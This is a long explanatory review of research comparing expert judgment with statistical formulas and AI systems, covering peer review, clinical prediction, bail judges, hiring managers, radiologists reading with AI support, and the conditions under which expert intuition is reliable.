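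Two other entries on the review form predicted citations better than the main score did. Reviewers had to say whether an accepted paper might have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, compared with 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, and that such papers get cited more.

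### Whether review scores predict what grants produce

In a much larger study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) analysed over 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008 and found that grants with better review scores led to more publications and citations. After they controlled for the applicant's track record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Many people took this as a vindication of peer review.

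Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), objected that the data included many grants with scores that would have no chance of funding today. NIH ranks applications by percentile, and lower is better. Some of the older grants had percentiles above 40, while NIH institutes now seldom fund anything beyond the 20th. Fang and colleagues therefore reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in what these grants produced. It predicted above-median citations barely better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 against 0.5 for chance. Of the grants with the best possible percentile, 17% produced no citations.

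The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Li and Agha found that even within the top 20 percentiles, a grant scored ten points better led on average to 1.3 more publications and 96 more citations, when the median grant had about 128 citations. That average difference is substantial, but it hardly helps to predict an individual grant's results, because grants with the same score vary enormously. A funder choosing between two good applications therefore faces the uncertainty that Fang and colleagues describe.

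Fang and colleagues also found no significant difference in output between neighbouring percentiles, and they consider scores from 3 to 20 uninformative. The finding does not establish this, because neighbouring percentiles differ by only about ten citations on average. A difference that small is easy to miss, but the differences add up over a wider range.

Selection also complicates these results, because both studies covered only funded grants and neither can show what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. In 2003–2007, 13% of the agency's standard research grants had scores worse than the normal cut-off. If officials chose these exceptions for their promise, the grants' success would make the scores look less informative than they are. Fang and colleagues point out that exceptions often received reduced budgets, which could have the opposite effect by lowering their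 output whatever their merit.

Citations are a weak measure of quality. They depend on how many people work on a topic, and an erroneous paper can keep collecting them. They also miss work that changes industrial practice or public policy. Acceptance or funding can itself bring attention, so comparing the citations of successful and unsuccessful work is unfair. The NeurIPS form asked about impact separately from quality, so reviewers who gave a sound but unexciting paper a high score were following their instructions. A low correlation with citations shows that scores are a poor forecast of influence, but it doesn't show how well they measure rigour, which the planted-error tests address more directly.

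Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers pick out the top 20% of applications and that the agency then fund some of them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already begun using a lottery for one of its grant programmes. A lottery would give up whatever small advantage the scores provide, which could add up to many citations over thousands of grants. But reviewers would no longer have to rank applications they can barely tell apart.

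## Expert predictions compared with statistical formulas

NIH reviewers could hardly predict which of the good grants would produce the most, but perhaps nobody could have. Comparing an expert's predictions with those of a statistical formula helps to settle whether better predictions were possible, because both predict the same outcome from the facts of the same case and so face the same uncertainty.

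*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the method to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable for each person. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

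A formula can work without numerical data. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from psychiatric examinations and social histories, and some were highly subjective, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The 343 patients fell into five categories of outcome. The figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce imply that the scale was right for about 81% of them, and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45%. The scale relied on the same sort of impressions as the psychiatrists, so its advantage seems to have come from how it combined them.

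### What the comparisons found

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. He judged that the clinicians did better in only one, and a later critic showed that this study's statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie. In another study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from aptitude and personality tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview. The formula used only one aptitude score and the student's high-school record. It did about as well as the counsellors for women, and for men it explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

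*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) extended the tally to 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with predictions ranging from medical diagnoses to business failures and football results. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl, who summarised the same studies in 1996, counted 64 wins for formulas, eight for experts and 64 rough ties. They counted a win only when the gap was reasonably large, such as 60% of predictions right against 50%.

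Experts matched the formula nearly half the time, but the formula had 64 clear wins to the experts' eight. If the two methods were equally good, we would expect a roughly even split. Longer training and experience made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl found no common feature, such as a profession or type of prediction, among the eight exceptions. They argue that a tie should count in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less to use, which is a good reason to use one but does not make it more accurate.

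Two later reviews looked at narrower fields. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. It found a modest advantage for formulas, 13% in the studies that met its strictest criteria. The two reviews searched much of the same literature, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) combined 25 samples of workers and students. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and later outcomes.

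| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance was 0.44, more than 50% higher than the experts' 0.28, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Neither method predicted performance well, since the formula explained 19% of the variation and the experts explained 8%. The near-tie in the last row is weak evidence that experts are better at some academic predictions, because the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. In one sample of 38, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

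### Knowledge and consistency in the lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as looking at the world through a lens. An admissions tutor cannot see an applicant's future grades, only cues such as test scores and school marks. Researchers who use this model fit two formulas to the same cues, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the tutor's judgments. They can then split the tutor's accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgments and outcomes, into four parts:

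accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is how well the best formula predicts the outcome from the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the tutor gives the cues the right relative weights.
- Rs is how closely the tutor's actual judgments follow the formula fitted to them. It is 1 if the tutor applies the same weights to every applicant.
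- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if the tutor departs from the usual weights for good reasons, for instance after noticing something that the cues leave out.

Suppose the best formula's predictions correlate 0.60 with later grades. Suppose also that the tutor's weights are fairly good (G = 0.80), that the tutor applies them unevenly (Rs = 0.70), and that the departures from them are pure noise (C = 0).

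| Who predicts | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor | 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.34 |
| The tutor, with the best weights but the same inconsistency | 1 × 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.42 |
| The tutor, with the same weights but perfect consistency | 0.80 × 0.60 × 1 | 0.48 |
| The best formula | 1 × 0.60 × 1 | 0.60 |

This tutor would gain more from becoming consistent than from learning better weights. Real insight, measured by C, could make up for the inconsistency, because every 0.10 of C adds about 0.06 to the tutor's accuracy. The tutor would need a C of about 0.25 to match the 0.48 accuracy of a perfectly consistent version, and about 0.46 to match the best formula. But Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 review of lens-model research by Karelaia and Hogarth in which C was typically zero or very small.

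A low Rs can reflect a complicated rule as well as noise. The formulas in these studies usually just add up weighted cues, so a tutor who consistently followed a more complicated rule, such as ignoring test scores when school marks are very high, would have an Rs below 1 even with no occasion noise. A good rule of this kind would produce a positive C, so the very small values of C suggest that such rules seldom help much. Having the tutor judge the same applicants twice would distinguish noise from a complicated rule.

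Grove and Meehl give a similar explanation for the formulas' success: people cannot work out the best weights in their heads, and they do not apply their own weights consistently. Some clinicians reply that they form a theory of the individual patient instead of calculating. Grove and Meehl answer that prediction from a theory works in astronomy because the theory is well supported and astronomers can measure everything it requires. They say no social science meets those conditions. A formula fitted to past cases needs no theory of why people relapse. Unforeseen events such as a job loss or a new friendship also affected the past cases, so the formula's error rate already allows for them.

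### Models of experts, and equal weights

If inconsistency reduces experts' accuracy so much, a formula that copies an expert should be more accurate than the expert. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the questionnaire scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. He then compared the formulas' output with those diagnoses, and by Grove and Meehl's account, all 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on.

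The improvement was small, much smaller than the tutor's rise from 0.34 to 0.48. But it seems dependable, since a 1981 review by Colin Camerer found the same pattern in 15 studies of various tasks. Goldberg measured accuracy against psychiatric diagnoses, which are themselves unreliable, and errors in those diagnoses would have lowered the measured accuracy of both the clinicians and the formulas.

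Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that randomly chosen weights did as well as weights copied from judges. Their finding casts doubt on one explanation of the earlier result, that the clinicians had chosen good weights and merely failed to apply them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that giving every cue the same weight does nearly as well as fitting the weights to data. The researcher still has to choose relevant cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

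An invented example shows why weights matter so little. Suppose school marks correlate 0.50 with college grades, a test correlates 0.35 with them, and marks and test correlate 0.30 with each other. The best formula gives school marks twice the weight of the test, and its predictions correlate 0.54 with college grades. If an admissions office instead puts both scores on the same scale and adds them, the correlation is 0.85 / √2.6 = 0.53. Most applicants who do well on one measure do fairly well on the other, so changing the weights hardly changes the ranking.

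Weights can still matter. In Grove and Meehl's summary of the 136 studies, formulas with fitted weights did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. One possible reason is that raw scores have different units. If a test is scored out of 800 and school marks out of 4, the sum depends almost entirely on the test score.

Experts do not easily learn to match even a crude formula. In a 1965 study, Goldberg gave judges 861 trials with MMPI profiles and told them after each one whether they had been right. Their accuracy still did not come close to that of a formula that weighted four variables equally.

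### Whether the experts had a fair chance

The experts had all the information the formula had in each of the 136 studies, and more in most of them, though clinicians have often complained that these studies deprived them of information. The experts' extra information makes the formulas' record more impressive, and it may explain some of the eight studies in which the experts predicted better.

Formulas may still need experts to supply the facts. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, argue that clinicians contribute information that frequency tables miss, but that a mechanical rule combines it better. With Wittman's scale, someone had to interview each patient before anyone could add up the scores, so a hospital may still need psychiatrists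 even if a formula outperforms them at the final step.

A related complaint is that prediction is the wrong task, because clinicians want to understand patients and change what happens to them. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will work better than the alternatives. That is true, but a formula that predicts who will relapse under usual care does not show which treatment would prevent the relapse, and most of the studies tested only the first kind of prediction.

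Grove and Meehl also reject the objection that statistics describe groups while a clinician treats one person. They ask the reader to imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or one with five. The odds clearly matter to his choice, even though he will fire only once. Grove and Meehl do concede one real difficulty, that each person belongs to many groups with different odds. Meehl was then 75, and his chance of dying within a year was above average for his age based on his heart valve, but below average based on his daily five-mile walk. Clinicians face the same difficulty whenever they rely on experience with similar patients, so it does not favor judgment over formulas.

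### Rare facts and the broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best argument for overruling a formula. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and we then learn that the professor is immobilised in a hip cast with a broken leg, anyone would ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for most formulas to include, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they may affect many cases.

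Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to show that, because experts seldom beat statistical formulas overall, they must usually be wrong when they disagree with one. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right, and an expert disagrees with it in 20 cases. In each of the 20, exactly one of them is right. If the expert is right in 12, the expert's total is 70 − 8 + 12 = 74, which beats the formula. If the expert is right in only eight, the total is 70 − 12 + 8 = 66, which is worse than the formula.

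They also explain why a hip cast is a poor model for most disagreements between experts and formulas. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone agrees what it prevents. But when a parole board believes that a prisoner has changed, both the change and its effect are uncertain.

However, the arithmetic applies only to the disagreements as a group. Suppose the expert is right in eight of the 20, and four of those eight are real broken legs. The other 16 disagreements come from poor weights or inconsistency, and the expert is right in four of them. An expert who overruled the formula only in the four broken-leg cases would score 74, better than either the formula or the unaided expert. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this possibility. They suggest that clinicians should require very strong grounds before overruling a formula, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea. Most comparisons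 cannot test it because the experts do not see the formula's predictions and so cannot deliberately overrule them.

### How researchers chose and scored the studies

The reviewers' tally of 136 excludes studies that reported only that the two methods did not differ significantly, without giving figures. Most of those would presumably have counted as ties, so the share of clear wins for formulas may be lower than 64 in 136. The tally also excludes comparisons in which experts could decline to judge difficult cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done. That second exclusion was fair, because experts who judge only easy cases are not tested on the same cases as the formula.

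Researchers may also have selectively published the results they liked. Grove and Meehl respond that many who ran these studies, including Meehl, hoped the clinicians would do well. This does not rule out unpublished studies, but the experts would need 56 unpublished wins, with none for the formulas, to match the formulas' total.

A more serious problem is that a formula can look good because researchers tested it on the same people they fitted it to. Suppose they take 30 students, the size of one of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues used, and five facts unrelated to grades, such as shoe size. The best-fitting formula will on average explain 5/29, or 17%, of the variation in those students' grades, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. But it would not help predict new students' grades.

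They corrected the formulas' results for this effect. With the strictest correction, which estimates how well a formula would do in a new sample if nobody refined its weights, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes in the table. Experts did not outperform the formulas on any of the five. So part of the formulas' lead in studies that made no such correction probably comes from this effect, although a simple count like Burgess's does not have this problem.

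### Formulas in new populations

A formula may also fail because the people it is applied to differ from those it was developed on. A clinic that borrows a formula from another city may have older or sicker patients, or the outcome may depend on different factors among them.

Grove and Meehl doubt that clinicians would often outperform a formula just because it was brought in from another setting. A formula with a 20% advantage elsewhere could lose half of it and still beat the local clinicians. Those clinicians also learned their habits from other patients in other places. Weighting all predictors equally offers further protection, because the weights are not fitted to one sample. Kuncel and colleagues argue the same for hiring, where they know of no case in which a useful predictor suddenly began to predict in the wrong direction.

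These arguments are reasonable, but they are not evidence that formulas stay accurate. Grove and Meehl admit they know of no general finding on how soon a formula goes out of date, and they recommend rechecking it every few years. Correlations also don't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. If relapse is twice as common in the new clinic, a formula may still rank the patients correctly while greatly underestimating each patient's risk. A clinic that treats everyone above a 20% risk would then miss many patients it meant to treat.

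### Diagnostic rules compared with doctors

Doctors use formulas of this kind to decide, for example, whether a patient with chest pain needs a scan for a blood clot in the lung. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies that had tested both such rules and doctors' judgment on the same patients. The review included only rules tested on patients from a different time, place or setting than those used to develop them, so fitting to the original sample could not inflate the rules' measured accuracy.

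The comparisons measured the share of patients each method cleared of the disease, since these patients may avoid further tests. They also measured the share of cleared patients who had the disease after all. In 36 of the 46 comparisons (78%), the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses. No rule beat the doctors on both measures at once.

In five of the 46, the doctors could also use the rule's result. Sanders and colleagues' counts for the other 41 can be roughly compared with the older literature. In the second column, a method counts as better if it did better on one measure and no worse on the other.

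| | Grove and Meehl, 136 studies | Sanders and colleagues, 41 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Formula better | 47% | 17% |
| About equal | 47% | 39% |
| Expert better | 6% | 34% |
| Each better on one measure | – | 10% |

Ties are common in both columns, but only the first shows a large lead for the formulas. The columns use different definitions of a win, and several of the 41 comparisons come from the same patients, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, the difference between the columns is too large to dismiss. It can't be explained simply by doctors being better judges than psychologists, because the 136 studies included medical diagnoses and the experts' eight wins did not come mainly from doctors.

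Different thresholds explain some of the results, as they did with mammograms. The PERC rule for lung clots clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. Kline and colleagues (2008) studied 8,138 emergency patients. The rule cleared 24%, and 1.3% of those had a clot or developed one soon afterwards. If doctors had cleared every patient whose risk they estimated at below 15%, they would have cleared 67%, of whom 3.0% had a clot. The rule was safer, but the doctors' judgment would have spared far more people a scan, so these results don't show which method was better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

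Accuracy was similar where the thresholds happened to be similar. Kabrhel and colleagues (2009) compared doctors with the Wells score, a points system for the same condition, in 7,940 patients. The doctors had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 70%, compared with 68% and 72% for the score.

The doctors also had advantages that many experts in the older studies lacked. They had examined the patients themselves, and in most of the comparisons they recorded their findings on a structured form, which may have made their judgment more systematic. Some of the rules also depend partly on that judgment. The Wells score, for example, gives points if the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than other explanations, which makes it harder for the score to outperform the doctor.

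The studies were mostly weak. Sanders and colleagues judged that 27 of the 31 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the biases do not all favour the same side. Researchers who calculated a rule's result afterwards may have known who had the disease, which would favour the rule. In some of the studies of ankle injuries, the doctors probably knew that every patient would have an X-ray anyway, so they risked little by writing that a bone was not broken. In two of the three ankle studies, doctors cleared more patients than the rule did. But in a randomized trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, emergency doctors who decided for themselves X-rayed 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% when the rule was applied. Doctors may be much more willing to rule out a fracture on a research form than to send a patient home without an X-ray.

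## Experts who may overrule a formula or an algorithm

At work, experts often see a formula's answer and may overrule it. Their employers hope they will follow it in ordinary cases and step in when they know an important fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. Since Grove and Meehl's work, researchers have tested whether experts do this, using records from employers and courts that show both the formula's advice and the expert's decision.

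### Hiring against a test score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm rated each of them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. New workers stayed about 25% longer once a firm had introduced the test. This saved the firms money, because they paid for several weeks of training and half of all workers left within 99 days.

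Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow or red applicant while leaving a better-rated one unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, that manager's hires left 6 to 7% sooner. Managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers if they had made them only when they knew something the test had missed. The managers do not seem to have been trading long service for fast work, because exceptions did not go with higher output in the six firms that recorded output per hour.

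The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

It is harder to know how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but managers later hired some of them, which allows a partial check. Green applicants hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants chosen before them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those first passed over for a red applicant, yellow applicants stayed 12% longer than the red ones, and green applicants stayed 14% longer. This comparison may favour the test, because the applicants hired later were probably among the best of those passed over.

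### Judging bail decisions when some outcomes are missing

American bail judges decide whether defendants go home or wait in jail before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) explains why it is difficult to compare these judges with an algorithm. Researchers can see what released defendants did, such as whether they missed a court date. But if the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done.

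Kleinberg and colleagues found ways to address this problem, and their algorithm did substantially better than the judges. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. But the judges had worked without the algorithm, so the study did not test overrides.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm gave points for facts such as earlier arrests and recommended detaining defendants with the highest risk score. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

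A strict judge may have few released defendants who miss court or are rearrested simply because the judge releases few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 75% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had released the 75% with the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so the researchers could not observe what they would have done if released.

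They estimated it from other judges' cases, which the court had assigned roughly at random. If one judge released almost everyone in the low-scoring group, that judge's cases would show how the whole group behaves. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can extend the trend, as in this invented example.

| Share of the low-scoring group that a judge releases | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
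| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 100% (projected) | 16% |

The algorithm's misconduct rate would thus be 16%. If the judge also released 75% of defendants, but chose different people and had a misconduct rate of 18%, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points compared with the algorithm's. Without random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

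An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overruling the algorithm at random.

The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so other aims, such as those they have in sentencing, should not explain why they seem to predict badly. Judges may have worried more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but the results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime taken separately. The projection to 100% is an assumption, though other ways of projecting gave similar results.

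Judges also follow recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can presumably point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before re-election, with little change in misconduct. How often people overrule an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of their trust in it.

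### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Radiologists often disagree when they read films without help, so a second opinion from an AI system should be valuable. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

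The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the system did not have, did improve their accuracy. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when its predictions were very confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same film. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease and a shadow on the film multiplies the odds of disease by four. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the AI has merely responded to the same shadow, its warning adds nothing and the probability stays at 31%. A radiologist who treats the warning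 as new evidence multiplies by four again and arrives at 16:9, or 64%. One who also gives the warning only half the weight that new evidence would deserve multiplies by √4, or 2, instead of the second four and arrives at 8:9, or 47%, which is still too high.

In their model, a radiologist whose only mistake was underweighting the AI would still benefit from it. Good advice can make a decision worse because of double counting. They calculate that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly.

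The algorithm dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate AI systems are now, but a more accurate system would not by itself prevent double counting. The reference standard was the pooled opinion of five senior radiologists, so it could be wrong too.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. People with AI outperformed people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

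The result of combining people with an AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
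| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. On the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, and they presumably rejected much good advice. Human-AI combinations also lost 0.27 when people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, although that gain was not statistically significant.

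Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative systems and finds much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, many of the systems tested are presumably older than those now in use.

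The benchmark in both reviews is slightly too demanding, because whichever side scores higher in an experiment has often had some luck, and the combination has to beat that inflated score. This could explain part of the average loss, but it is unlikely to explain the contrast between +0.46 and −0.54. If that contrast persists, human oversight will improve accuracy on fewer tasks as AI systems get better, because people will outperform them less often.

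Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person make every final decision. In the 2026 review, combinations of the two did better against both benchmarks when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### AI built into breast screening

The Swedish trial MASAI tested one such division of labour on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, randomly assigned either to Sweden's usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score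 of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, after a screen that found nothing. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AusDoc's headline overstates the result. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Radiologists also had 44% less reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

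The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. The AI group therefore had about 77 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed after the trial's follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the ducts, which makes harmless cancers a less likely explanation for the rise but does not rule them out.

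MASAI is consistent with the meta-analyses. It shows that radiologists with AI did at least as well as radiologists without it, which is also what most experiments find, but it had no group screened by AI alone and so can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks on the films. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, so nobody yet knows whether the results would hold in another country or with another system.

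### What the better judges did differently

The six or so bail judges who improved on the algorithm are the most direct evidence of what makes an override helpful. Their overrides seem to have helped because of how they used facts that the algorithm left out. They overruled it no less often than the other judges did, and the defendants involved looked no different on the facts it used. They were no more experienced, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

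Angelova and colleagues tested this much as Goldberg had tested clinicians, by building a model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The less accurate judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had, so whatever else they considered mostly added noise. The better judges outperformed their model, so their departures from it contained useful information.

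In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less accurate ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants, although that case had almost no bearing on the next one.

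Overrides thus tend to help when the expert knows a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, such as a patient's clinical history. They tend to do harm when the expert reweighs facts the algorithm has already used, counts them twice, or reacts to something vivid but uninformative. The explanation for the judges is only suggestive, because their habits were not randomly assigned.

A court cannot simply reserve overrides for its best judges. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably which ones did. The facts that the better judges used may be easier to identify than the judges themselves. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so much of what the better ones noticed was already in that report, and a revised algorithm could use it too.

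## When expertise can be trusted and when more judges help

Most bail judges made worse decisions than a simple points system, yet fingerprint examiners declared a false match in only 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain such contrasts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose quick judgments were impressively good, while Kahneman had mostly studied errors. They had expected to disagree, but they reached a shared explanation.

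They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of a pattern learned earlier. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell when a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found real warning signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

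Such skill depends on an environment with regular cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and on a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Stock-picking lacks such cues, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict its future. Feedback can also mislead. One physician in the early 20th century correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

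Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, compared the tasks that experts do well with those they do badly. Experts tend to do well when they judge things that stay the same, such as soil or grain, and when similar problems recur and feedback is available. They tend to do badly when they judge human behaviour. Shanteau's list of poor performers includes court judges, psychiatrists and college admissions officers.

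Lists of professions are a rough guide, though. Shanteau counted insurance analysts among the good performers, but the underwriters in the noise audit typically differed by 55%. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think people are normally skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, so it is safer to judge expertise by task than by profession. The table applies their two conditions to five groups.

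| Experts | Regular cues | Prompt feedback | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Strong for temperature and rain, weaker for hail | Yes, usually within days | More successful with temperature and rain than with hail |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | Strong for obvious tumours, weak for early ones | Soon for women they recall, but up to years later for women they clear | Sensitivity from 37% to 85% among ten readers |
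| Examiners | Strong for short factual answers, weaker for essays | Quick, but only from senior examiners' marks | Exactly the definitive mark on 94.7% of physics checks, but a 0.52 chance of the definitive grade in English language and literature |
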